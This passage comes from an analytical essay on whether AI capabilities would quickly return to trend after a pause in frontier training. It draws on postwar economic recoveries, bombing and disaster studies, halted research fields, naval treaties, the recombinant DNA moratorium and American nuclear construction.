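| 20 | 93% | 0.4 points | 3 years |
| 30 | 96% | 0.2 points | 2 years |

This is very gradual catch-up. Thirty years after the war, the country is still two years behind. The model also assumes that technology improves at its usual rate throughout the war, so the path the country returns to keeps rising.

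### West Germany's recovery

Actual recoveries after 1945 were much faster. Most economies shattered by the war regained their prewar output within five years, according to a column by the economic historian Tamás Vonyó for the policy site VoxEU. West Germany then grew by nearly 8% a year from 1950 to 1959, faster than any other country in Europe.

West Germany "did not restart from scratch" after the war, as Vonyó remarks in an article from Bocconi University. Its factories had largely survived. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) puts output in the western occupation zones in 1948 at 64% of its 1938 level. In the Solow model, a war would have to destroy about three quarters of the capital stock to cut output that far. Yet industrial capacity in 1948 was 13% higher than in 1936, because German firms had built more during the war than bombing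 and dismantling took away. Millions of refugees from the east had also enlarged the workforce.

German output had collapsed because the economy could no longer use the capital and labour it had. From mid-1944, Allied bombers concentrated on power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways. Coal could not reach the factories, and output fell by about two thirds within a year. As late as 1947, West German mines produced only 52% as much coal as in 1938. When supplies returned, total factor productivity, or output relative to the capital and labour used, rose by 15 to 20% a year between 1946 and 1950.

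Growth in the 1950s doesn't match the model either. With α at one third, capital per worker should grow three times as fast as output per worker while a country catches up. West German capital grew by about 6% a year, more slowly than output. Eichengreen and Ritschl conclude that rapid growth still came mainly from productivity recovering after its wartime collapse. Crafts (2018), in *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth*, infers from their figures that reconstruction may have contributed as much as 3.5 percentage points of the 5.4% annual productivity growth that decade.

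West Germany's experience therefore combines two kinds of recovery. A country can restart idle factories within a few years of removing whatever stopped them, but replacing factories that no longer exist takes decades, at least at the savings rates in Solow's model.

### Jánossy's trend line

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy proposed in the 1960s that the skills of the workforce determine the growth path an economy returns to after a war. A war can wreck machines and disrupt supplies without changing what most people know how to do. Afterwards, output rises quickly until equipment and organisation again match the available skills, and then growth slows. On this view, a country eventually produces about as much as it would have without the war.

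Economists have tested the idea by asking whether countries that fell further behind in the 1940s grew faster later. Rolf Dumke found in 1990 that they did. Peter Temin also found an effect of reconstruction in 2002, but countries with more of their workers in agriculture grew faster too. Vonyó's *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008) followed the same countries over several periods instead of comparing one average for each. It found that reconstruction explained most of the growth of the core industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, and most of the differences between them. In poorer countries at the edge of western Europe, the movement of workers out of farming mattered more.

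In later estimates, the effect is larger and lasts longer. The Marginal Revolution blog post *How much did World War II boost post-war growth?* (2016) quotes a calculation by Petros Milionis and Vonyó that world growth between 1950 and 1975 would have been 40% lower on average without reconstruction. They found that the effect lasted until the mid-1970s. Such a long effect is consistent with the slow rebuilding in the table above, but it also makes the estimate less certain, because so much else raised growth over the same 25 years.

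Eastern Europe's postwar experience supports Jánossy's emphasis on skills. Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union lost between 10 and 20% of their populations from 1939 to 1950, through killing, expulsion and flight. Many businesses lost their owners, managers and skilled workers. In his VoxEU column, Vonyó argues that these losses led to low investment and weak reconstruction, which explain more of the region's later lag than socialism does. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of research on bombing, reports that the populations of bombed West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones did, while those of East German cities did not. Lost skills could explain that difference, but so could the new border and central planning.

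Jánossy's claim is hard to refute because nobody can observe the trend line directly. Drawing one straight trend through the years before and after the war assumes that output is trend-stationary. Crafts notes that Jánossy himself arguably believed the trend's slope changed between periods, depending on how much people invested in skills. Growth beyond the prewar trend could then mean that the line had become steeper.

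### Countries that passed their old trend

Several countries went well beyond their prewar trends. In Angus Maddison's historical estimates, output per person in Japan grew by about 2.3% a year from 1913 to 1938. At that pace it would have slightly more than doubled between 1938 and 1973, but it rose to over four and a half times its 1938 level. Rebuilding cannot explain most of this. Even in Britain, which had far less to rebuild, output per person in 1973 was more than a third above its prewar trend, so part of the boom was shared by countries with very different amounts of damage.

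The prewar trend may also be too low a standard. West German output per hour was always below 75% of the British level before 1950, but caught up in the 1960s. Eichengreen and Ritschl argue that Germany in 1938 was still below its potential because of the First World War, the inflation of the 1920s and the Depression. Some of the growth that took West Germany past the 1938 trend may therefore have been a delayed recovery from those shocks.

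Structural change is another explanation. Workers who leave small farms for factories produce more, so a country with many farmers can grow quickly for as long as they keep moving. Temin's results favour this explanation. Kelly (2025) argues in *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age* that the usual statistics understate its importance. Eichengreen and Ritschl think it contributed much less to West Germany's growth than the rebound in productivity did.

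Mancur Olson, an American political economist, argued that cartels and interest groups accumulate in stable societies and hold back growth. He thought Germany and Japan recovered quickly because defeat and occupation had removed these groups. Eichengreen and Ritschl find little support for this in West Germany, where collective bargaining soon returned and much of the 1930s regulation stayed in force for decades. They think the stability of these arrangements helped the recovery.

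European and Japanese firms also had a large backlog of proven technology and methods to copy by 1945, because American companies had developed mass production and modern management while depression and war kept other countries from adopting them. Moses Abramovitz's *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) compared 16 industrial countries from 1870 onwards to examine when countries manage to exploit such a backlog. Countries that started with lower productivity tended to grow faster, but the tendency was much stronger in the quarter-century after the Second World War than before it.

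Abramovitz argued that being behind only gives a country the opportunity to catch up. The country also needs what he called social capability, the education and the commercial, financial and political institutions needed to use advanced methods. How quickly it catches up depends on how easily knowledge crosses borders, how freely workers can change jobs and regions, and whether demand is steady enough for firms to invest. Western Europe and Japan met these conditions unusually well after 1945, with educated workforces, spare labour on their farms and growing trade with the United States. Many poorer countries had more to copy but did not catch up.

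### Bombed cities and districts

Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them leaves too many possible explanations. Several economists have instead compared places within one country that suffered different amounts of bombing.

*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) studies the populations of 303 Japanese cities, some of which American air raids had flattened and others of which they had left almost untouched. It regresses each city's growth from 1947 to 1960 on its growth from 1940 to 1947. If the damage was permanent, the coefficient should be zero, because a city that shrank during the war would afterwards grow no faster than the rest. If cities fully recovered, it should be −1. In the notation used earlier for recessions, the coefficient is ρ − 1, where ρ is the share of the loss that remains in 1960.

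City populations also changed during the war for other reasons, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of the change that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per resident. This gives their test an advantage over most unit root tests, in which researchers have to infer shocks from the series itself. The coefficient was −1.05, which means complete recovery by 1960. After adjustment for each city's growth before the war, it was −0.76, so about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960. By 1965 the adjusted coefficient was −1.03, which means the recovery was complete.

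The recovery may simply reflect refugees returning home, since in the cities with casualties an average of only 1% of residents died, and most of the population loss came from people whose houses had burned. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are harder to explain this way. By the study's figures, which understate the deaths, the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of the people in Hiroshima and 8.5% in Nagasaki. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, Hiroshima somewhat later than most, even though survivors faced discrimination and people elsewhere feared radiation. Reconstruction subsidies explained less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities, whose populations grew by 55 to 96% between 1947 and 1960. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, a follow-up by Davis and Weinstein, examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities and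 found that a bombed city typically regained its share of manufacturing and even its particular industries.

These are recoveries in relative size. Even if bombing had made all of Japan permanently poorer by the same proportion, each city could have regained its old share of the population, because the geography that made it attractive, such as a harbour or a plain, survived the bombing.

Vietnam is a more demanding test, because it was far poorer and the bombing was heavier. American forces dropped at least three times the weight of bombs they used in the Second World War. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, asked whether the destruction had created poverty traps. In a poverty trap, people are so poor that they consume everything they produce, so they never rebuild their capital and the recovery that Solow's model predicts does not begin.

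Miguel and Roland compared 584 districts, a tenth of which had received about 70% of the bombs, missiles and rockets. American commanders may have bombed places that would have been poor anyway, so the study relied on each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South Vietnam, where the bombing was heaviest. Diplomats set that line in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with the prospects of nearby districts.

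Bombing had an estimated effect close to zero on poverty in 1999, when 41% of the population was poor. An average amount of bombing raised the poverty rate by an estimated 0.8 percentage points (95% interval −1.9 to 3.5). Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in 1992–93, though the estimate was not statistically significant. By 2002, consumption had grown about ten percentage points more in a province with average bombing than in one with none. Solow's model predicts this pattern of a poor start followed by faster growth. The government also helped by investing more in damaged regions in the early 1980s.

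Miguel and Roland (2023), in *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*, corrected a map-coordinate conversion error that had placed the districts about two degrees too far north. The estimates changed only modestly. The larger limitation is that comparing districts cannot measure the war's damage to Vietnam as a whole. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand. The war may explain part of that difference, but so may decades of different economic policies.

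Newer studies with finer data find lasting damage. *The Long-Term Impacts of Bombing Vietnam on Occupations Over Cohorts* (Le Thy Ha, 2026) compares villages in the former South Vietnam. The US military gave each village a security score and rounded it, so two nearly identical villages could fall on opposite sides of a cut-off and receive very different amounts of bombing. The average level of bombing raised the share of people in low-skilled work by about ten percentage points in 2018, even among those born after the war. It also reduced incomes by more than half. Le Thy Ha estimates that the effect on occupations takes 1.3 to 1.6 generations to disappear, which would make it a very slow recovery rather than a permanent loss.

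An income loss of more than half is surprisingly large, since the study finds no lasting effect on education or population. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, and the direction fits evidence from a neighboring area.

*Collateral Damage* (2024), a study of the American bombing of Laos, found that the most heavily bombed regions were still less developed almost fifty years after the war. A one-standard-deviation increase in bombing was associated with 7.1% lower GDP per person.

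Whole countries recover less reliably than cities do. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Transition Report 2022-23* reviewed two centuries of wars, comparing each country with similar countries that had stayed at peace. It found that GDP per person returned to the comparison countries' trend within five years in 29% of cases, and was still below that trend 25 years later in almost half. The famous recoveries of West Germany and Japan were unusual.

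### Storms and earthquakes

Natural disasters destroy capital without most of the political upheaval of a war, so they should be a cleaner test of the Solow model. Economists have proposed four accounts of what happens to output afterwards:

- Creative destruction: growth speeds up soon after the disaster, because people replace what they lost, aid arrives and disruption encourages new methods.
- Building back better: growth slows at first, but modern equipment replaces outdated equipment and eventually lifts output above the old trend.
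- Recovery to trend: output falls, then catches up as Solow's model predicts.
- No recovery: growth resumes, but output stays below its old path, partly because families rebuild their homes with money that would otherwise have gone into productive investment.

Recovery to trend is the gradual catch-up described earlier for AI, and no recovery is the constant delay.

The best-known evidence for creative destruction is a 2002 study in which Mark Skidmore and Hideki Toya compared average growth in 89 countries between 1960 and 1990 with how often disasters struck. Countries with more storms and floods grew faster, and their schooling and productivity rose more. Skidmore and Toya suggested that people who expect storms to wreck buildings invest more in education instead. Countries with more earthquakes and volcanic eruptions saw no such benefit. However, storm-prone countries differ from others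 in many ways, such as access to the sea, and any of these could have raised their growth.

*The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) avoids this problem by comparing each country with itself in different years. It reconstructs the winds of 6,712 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008 on a fine grid and averages them over each country's area to measure its yearly exposure. Some countries always get more cyclones than others, but the timing of storms within a country is close to random, so a difference in growth after years of high exposure is probably an effect of the storms.

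After cyclones, national income fell below its earlier trend and had not recovered 20 years later. A cyclone year at the 90th percentile of severity lowered income per person by 7.4% after two decades, equivalent to a delay of 3.7 years. At the 99th percentile, the loss was 14.9%. Rich and poor countries followed the same pattern, and losses were larger in countries with less experience of cyclones.

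The timing of the loss, like its persistence, is hard to reconcile with the Solow model. In the model, output falls at once and the shortfall then shrinks. After a cyclone, growth was slightly below normal for about 15 years, so the shortfall and the resulting delay grew throughout, and the delay then stayed constant. The reduction in growth in any one year was too small for a casual observer to notice.

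Hsiang and Jina's simulations of a world without cyclones are less convincing. They imply that cyclones account for a difference of 6.2 percentage points in annual growth between China and the Philippines. The actual difference was 5.6 points, so the simulations would leave none of it attributable to China's economic reforms. Hsiang and Jina advise caution about them. The result suggests that adding up the estimated effect of every storm overstates the damage in countries that storms hit often, perhaps because people there have adapted.

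Other researchers found no lasting loss even from the worst disasters. *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues, 2013) compared each affected country's output after the disaster with that of a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same path beforehand. Only extremely large disasters reduced output, and that result came from two countries where revolutions followed, Nicaragua after its 1972 earthquake and Iran after its 1978 earthquake. The 2010 working-paper version reports that the effect was no longer significant once the study accounted for the revolutions.

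### Why the disaster studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they measure disasters differently. Many studies use a database of losses that governments and aid agencies report. Rich countries have more property to lose but also better buildings and records, so reported losses depend on conditions that also affect growth. Hsiang and Jina use wind speed, which doesn't depend on those conditions, and this is a good reason to give their estimates more weight than those based on reported losses.

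The studies also differ in how small an effect they could detect. Hsiang and Jina combined thousands of storms. Cavallo and colleagues found no significant loss, but they had only a few catastrophes to study, and many other things can change a country's output by several percent over a decade. They could therefore have missed a loss of 5%, which would matter a great deal to the country.

Researchers estimating an earthquake's economic effect should exclude the damage from a later revolution if the two were unrelated. But in Nicaragua, anger at the government's misuse of earthquake aid strengthened the opposition that overthrew it in 1979. To the extent that the earthquake led to the revolution, the revolution's economic damage is part of the earthquake's effect.

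Much of the disagreement over bombing comes from studying areas of different sizes. People and money move easily between districts of one country, and a government can tax undamaged regions to rebuild damaged ones. Districts then become more alike even if the country as a whole remains poorer. District averages can also hide villages that never recovered. Miguel and Roland's finding for districts and Le Thy Ha's for villages could therefore both be right, but neither study measures the national loss.

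In these studies, recovery is most complete for the size and rank of places within a country and least reliable for national income. National income is more relevant to forecasting AI, because the question is whether the frontier returns to trend. A company that regained its old market share after a pause would resemble a Japanese city that regained its old share of the population, and its recovery would not show that the frontier had returned to trend.

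### What an AI pause leaves intact

War destroys capital but leaves much of the knowledge of how to use it, although it can also damage science. A training-only pause stops some of the learning while leaving chips and data centres intact. Lost capital and lost learning have very different effects in the Solow model.

Suppose that a war destroys nothing in the example country, but technology stops improving for two years and then resumes growing at 2% a year, about 4% below its old path. Output is at first a little less than 3% below trend, because the country still has almost all the capital it would have had. But it now has more capital than usual for its level of technology, so an extra machine earns less and investment slows. Over the following decades the shortfall widens to about 4% and stays there. Diminishing returns therefore widen the gap, whereas they would close it if the country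 had lost capital instead. Extra chips could soften the effect of a training pause, as capital does at first in this example, but they would not by themselves restore the missing knowledge.

A full freeze resembles a war more closely, since it leaves developers with fewer chips than they would have had. The recovery could be far quicker than in the table above, because the gap closes at a rate that depends on how fast capital normally grows and wears out. If the stock of AI chips would have doubled every year and a fifth of it became obsolete each year, the same formula with α at one third gives a half-life of about 14 months instead of 13 years. This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that developers spend a fixed share of their output on chips and that factories can fill the extra orders, which they might not be able to do just after a freeze.

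European firms could copy a backlog of proven American methods. That is a poor precedent for a pause in frontier training by every developer, because no developer would be ahead for the others to copy. A company that paused alone could still learn from its rivals.

West Germany's restart is a better comparison, up to a point, because equipment and skills were still in place when work resumed, as they were after the lockdowns of 2020. Eastern Europe illustrates the risk of a longer pause, in which researchers might leave the field and take skills with them that new chips cannot replace. Jánossy's argument applies to both cases. If AI researchers' skills kept improving during a pause, the level to which capabilities could quickly return would keep rising too, by an amount that would depend on how much researchers could learn without training larger models.

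## What happened when research or a technology was halted

Recessions and wars mostly interrupt production, but sometimes research itself or the development of a whole technology has stopped. These cases are the closest precedents for an AI pause because they interrupted technical progress directly. They are far rarer than recessions, and only a handful have good data.

A halt can make a field lose time, people and practical skill, and the field recovers from each loss differently. Lost time leaves a constant delay if the field resumes at its old pace. When researchers move to other work or students choose other careers, the smaller field works more slowly, so the delay keeps growing until newcomers replace them. Teams also lose practical skills that they don't use during a halt, but they regain them with practice, so the extra delay from this loss should be temporary.

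### Departments that lost scientists or buildings

After Hitler took power in 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some science departments in Germany and Austria lost many of their scientists, some lost many of their buildings, and others lost little of either. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these differences to compare how the two kinds of loss affected research output. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing targeted departments whose research was already in decline, so the losses probably caused the later differences in output.

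A 10% loss of scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the reduction did not persist. The buildings and equipment recovered much as they did in Japan's bombed cities.

Only the loss of people had lasting effects, even though universities can replace both professors and buildings. Waldinger found that dismissing star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals, because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists. A department that lost its best physicist in 1933 also lost scientists who would have come to work with that physicist.

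Two things limit what this implies for AI. First, many of the dismissed scientists continued their research in Britain or the United States, so science as a whole lost only the work of those who left research or could do less of it elsewhere. Similarly, researchers who left a paused AI company for a rival would still contribute to the frontier. Second, science in the 1930s needed fairly little equipment, whereas AI research needs enormous numbers of chips, so the small effect of bombing on universities is poor evidence that AI developers could easily do without new hardware.

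### Scientists cut off from the frontier

The First World War did less damage to the universities of the main scientific powers, because little of the fighting took place in the United States, Britain or Germany. But it cut scientists off from the newest work from the other side. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how this affected their research.

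Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The interruption lasted well beyond the First World War. Scientists in the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and the other Central Powers until 1926. Entry stamps in Harvard's library show that a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication before the war. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s, and delivery times did not get close to normal until 1927.

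Citations to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Scientists were probably unaware of the newer work rather than spiteful, because they went on citing enemy research published before 1914 as often as expected.

Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared fields that had relied on the other camp's best work with fields that had relied on work from their own country. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research went to the Central countries, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Scientists who had depended on the other camp's research also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, and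 fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

Access to the very best research seems to have mattered most. Losing access to the most-cited 1% of papers reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. Output also fell most among the most productive scientists.

By 1930, four years after the boycott ended, the output of scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not recovered relative to that of their colleagues. This weakens the case for an overhang. Both camps had kept working, so by the early 1920s each had produced years of results that the other had not read, but this backlog did not lead to a visible burst of catch-up.

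The result may not hold for younger scientists, because the study includes only those who already had a university post by 1914, to keep the comparison clean. By 1930 all of them were at least 16 years into their careers. Younger scientists had fewer old habits and collaborations to rebuild and may have recovered faster. Physicists also worked out quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, mostly while the boycott was still in force, so a lasting loss for one generation of scientists in the affected fields is compatible with rapid progress in science overall.

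An AI pause would also differ from the 1910s, when frontier research continued but some scientists lost access to it. If every developer stopped frontier training, researchers could still study everything that already existed, but they would have no new frontier models to learn from.

### Skill that fades without use

Engineers have known since the 1930s that the labour needed to build each aeroplane falls as a factory builds more. The usual rule of thumb is that it falls by about 20% each time total output doubles. The rule treats experience as permanent, so a plane built ten years ago counts as much as one built last month. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, tested this assumption with data on the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner.

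Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStars between 1970 and 1984. At first, the labour needed per plane fell as the company built more of them. The 112th, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Then the hours began to rise, and they peaked again at the 181st plane in March 1980, when output was also high. Idle workers kept on during the production slump don't seem to explain this peak, because hours per plane should then have peaked when output was lowest.

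Benkard explains the rise by letting experience decay:

experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

Labour per plane is then proportional to experience raised to the power −0.63, so doubling experience cuts labour by about 35%. At a monthly survival rate of 0.96, 61% of a factory's experience is left after a year (0.96¹² = 0.61). Allowing experience to decay accounts for both the fall in hours and the later rise. Neither a strike in late 1977 nor changes in the price of materials explains the rise.

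Much of this forgetting happens because workers leave or change jobs. Aircraft makers lay off workers when orders fall and often cannot get the same people back. At Lockheed, a union agreement gave senior workers first claim on better jobs and let them displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

The same equation shows what a complete halt would do. Suppose a factory has built planes at a steady rate for long enough that its experience has levelled off, then stops entirely and later resumes at the old rate. The table gives the extra labour each plane needs compared with no halt.

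| Length of halt | On restarting | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 17% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 12 months | 36% | 19% | 10% | 6% |
| 24 months | 85% | 36% | 18% | 10% |

After a one-year halt in production, building a plane takes over a third more labour at first, but manufacturers regain half of the lost experience within 17 months. Ordinary work at the usual pace restores the skill, but it does not recover lost research time.

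Manufacturers also lose some experience when they switch to a new product. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the plane with a different cargo layout. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of experience carried over between the versions, so the first short one needed about 25% more labour than a standard one would have. During a training-only pause, engineers could keep practising on small models, but that experience may likewise carry over only partly to large ones.

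Still, the rate of decay probably doesn't carry over to AI. Benkard notes that researchers had documented forgetting only in the aircraft, shipbuilding and service franchise industries. All three are labour-intensive, depend on what individual workers learn, and have high turnover. Much of what an AI developer knows is in code and written records, which don't decay in the same way. A developer that kept its staff would also avoid the main cause of forgetting at Lockheed.

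### A search for technologies that jumped back to trend

In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked more broadly whether any technology had followed the pattern the overhang argument predicts. In that pattern, steady progress is interrupted, and then a burst of progress returns the technology to its old trend.

He looked through several hundred graphs. Most came from a database of the costs and production of 135 technologies over time, and the rest from 21 AI Impacts case studies of sudden technological progress. When a graph had the right shape, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the interruption, and whether better inputs had driven the growth afterwards. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later made fully legal again.

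The amount of data that optical fibre cables could carry stalled and then rose rapidly back to trend. The stall came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three separate improvements at once, while earlier ones had mostly needed one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as engineers exhausted one design and moved to another. Since none of these slowdowns was caused by a ban, they don't show what happens after one.

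The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. During the ban, industry in general became more efficient and other countries kept brewing and distilling, so cheaper alcohol should have been possible as soon as sales resumed in 1933. Heninger could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less afterwards than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

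The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. In 1947 John Cobb set a new record of 394 miles per hour, which stood for 16 years. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In August 1963 Craig Breedlove reached 407 miles per hour in a car with an engine from a fighter plane, and by the end of 1965 he had passed 600. The record was still slightly below the old trend, and another long pause followed.

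Heninger concluded that overhangs are uncommon. He thought AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace after a ban, if governments lifted the ban at all. He still thought an overhang was plausible enough to worry about.

### The objection that little was improving meanwhile

Overhangs may be rare because hardly any technology has stopped for an outside reason while its most important input kept improving. Only two of the cases Heninger describes clearly fit that description. One, alcohol, lacks the necessary price data. The other, the land speed record, nearly returned to trend. His search therefore shows that overhangs seldom occur, but it gives little evidence of how likely one is when a field stops while its main input keeps improving.

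He replies that AI may not meet this condition either. Record-breaking cars used a negligible share of the world's jet engines, so the pause in racing had no effect on engine development. AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so a pause could also slow chip improvement. The online post *against argument from overhang risk* makes the same point, but a commenter replies that video games funded much of the early hardware and that AI chips have uses besides training frontier models. The racing example can't settle this disagreement, which depends on the chip market.

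### Warships after the naval treaties

Battleships offer another test, because governments agreed to stop building them while aircraft went on improving. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited how many capital ships, the largest warships, each navy could have. With few exceptions, navies could build new ones only to replace ships that had served 20 years, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and later agreements extended or modified parts of it.

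American naval construction afterwards looks like a large overhang. In one dataset, the tonnage of the US Navy grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The navy had seven large aircraft carriers when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and it added about two dozen more and scores of smaller ones during the war.

When a reader suggested this example, Heninger examined tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. He found an overhang-like pattern for the United States and possibly Italy, but not for the other great powers. After talking to a specialist in naval history, he decided not to trust the data. The figures do not distinguish warships from supply ships or active ships from those in reserve, and at some points they seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Even perfect figures would mostly show how much each country was spending on its navy. The United States built so many ships in the 1940s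 because it was at war, and would have done so with or without an earlier treaty.

Individual ship designs are a better guide to the technology. In 1921 an American shipyard launched the battleship *Washington*, with eight 16-inch guns and a planned speed of 21 knots. The treaty stopped its completion, and the navy sank the unfinished hull as a target in 1924. A new *Washington*, which entered service in 1941, was only slightly heavier and carried nine 16-inch guns, but it could reach about 28 knots. Lighter and more powerful machinery had become available by then, and the designers could use it at once.

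Japan's largest battleship guns, however, were delayed. Before the treaty, Japan had planned four 47,500-ton battleships with 18-inch guns for the 1920s. It cancelled them, and its first battleship with guns of that size, the *Yamato*, did not enter service until December 1941. It is doubtful that Japan could have afforded the original ships, but if it could, the delay was about as long as the treaty lasted. Shipbuilders could use better engines from other industries, but nobody outside the navies was developing naval guns that large.

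Naval aviation benefited most from the treaty, which allowed a limited number of carriers. Navies could keep practising with them, and the United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Over the same years, aircraft designers moved from biplanes to faster monoplanes with much stronger engines. By the early 1940s, carriers could strike targets far beyond the range of any gun. The treaties had delayed the kind of ship they restricted, but the total power of the fleets had still grown enormously. A limit on AI training compute could similarly shift effort towards methods it still allowed.

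The naval case therefore partly supports the objection to Heninger's survey. When the restrictions ended, navies could use advances from outside battleship building, but they still lacked those that depended on building battleships. They also needed wartime funding to use the backlog quickly.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried about creating dangerous microbes. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to put off some of these experiments. The Academy had no power to enforce the request, but researchers followed it. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which still prohibited some experiments but allowed others with precautions that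 depended on the risk.

The field then advanced very quickly. In 1978 scientists at Genentech and the City of Hope hospital in California produced human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. It's hard to find any sign of lasting harm to the field. But the technique was barely two years old when the moratorium began, so there was no trend from which to measure a delay. Insulin might have come seven months earlier without the pause, and nobody could detect such a delay in a field changing so fast. Forecasters of AI want to know about this kind of constant delay.

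Research could restart quickly because the moratorium lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, so molecular biologists kept their jobs, laboratories and skills. It also helped that related methods, including ways of making DNA chemically, kept improving. The rules that followed affected progress for longer than the moratorium did. Genentech's rivals at Harvard had to take their work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in England, while the Genentech team used synthetic DNA, which the American rules restricted less.

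Moratoria can last longer than planned. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, but the pause lasted a year.

### American nuclear reactors

Nuclear power in the United States had a much longer interruption. Between the late 1970s and 2013, no company began building an American power reactor that it later finished. Existing reactors kept running, and computers, materials and engineering methods improved greatly. If advances in other fields were enough to return a technology to trend, the next reactors should have been cheap and quick to build.

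Work on two nuclear reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began in 2013. They started operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. A similar pair in South Carolina cost so much that the owners abandoned them in 2017, a few months after Westinghouse, which had designed all four, filed for bankruptcy. The industry had few managers, welders or suppliers with recent experience of such a project. The second Vogtle reactor went better than the first, as one would expect if the workforce was relearning how to build reactors.

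Lost skill was only one of Vogtle's problems. American reactors had already become much more expensive to build before the long gap, largely because of stricter safety rules that stayed in force, and Vogtle also used a new design. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the overrun the gap caused. South Korea kept building reactors throughout and avoided a comparable rise in costs, but it also had standard designs and a different system of regulation.

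Heninger uses nuclear power to show that even enthusiasts expect little from an overhang. Supporters hope that lighter regulation could cut construction costs to a tenth of what they are now, back to their 1960s level. Nobody predicts that costs would fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now, about a million times lower. The comparison is a little unfair, because he fitted that trend to only four years of data, and the cost of concrete and steel alone would have stopped the fall long before. But it is realistic to expect costs to return only to their old level in an industry that has lost much of its workforce.

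### When halted fields caught up

None of these fields demonstrably returned to its full earlier trend. Those that came closest could restart with an input that outsiders had kept improving. For racing cars, this input was jet engines, and for navies it was aircraft and ship machinery. Access to the input mattered as much as its existence, since jet engines existed for well over a decade before they were used in a record-breaking car.

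Recovery also required people to stay in the field. Molecular biologists were still in their laboratories when the moratorium ended, and they restarted at once. American reactor builders had retired or moved on, and decades of improvement in computers did not make up for their absence. The departments Waldinger studied show that losing a field's best people can do lasting damage even when the institutions survive. Being out of practice is less serious if the staff remain, because they gradually regain their skills through ordinary work.

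A burst of progress needs money as well. Wartime budgets paid for the carriers, while the land speed record went unbroken for years partly because few people cared enough to finance an attempt. The restrictions also have to end in practice, and American reactor builders never got back the rules of the 1960s.

A training-only pause of a few months could meet all these conditions if chips kept improving and companies kept their researchers. A research pause could not meet them as fully, because it would leave no backlog of new training methods. If either kind of pause lasted several years, the AI industry would begin to look more like the American reactor industry, especially if students stopped entering the field.

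## Compute that keeps growing during a pause

During a training-only or research pause, factories would keep making AI chips, so developers could restart with far more compute than they had when they stopped. If a model's capability depends mainly on the chips and methods available when its training starts, developers could be back near trend after one training run. But if capability builds up through research over time, they would have to make up the months they lost.

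### Catching up in one training run

In the simpler model, capability depends only on effective compute at the time of training. It doesn't depend on earlier AI systems, so a developer can skip the generations it would have trained during the pause. After a 12-month training-only pause, the developer has the chips and methods it would have had without the pause. It starts the training run it would have started on that date and returns to trend when the run finishes. The overhang argument of 2023 relies on this model.

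After a 12-month research pause, only the supply of chips is where it would have been without the pause. If chips account for half of the growth in effective compute, as in the earlier example, the first training run after the pause recovers six months of the delay, and capabilities then stay six months behind trend.

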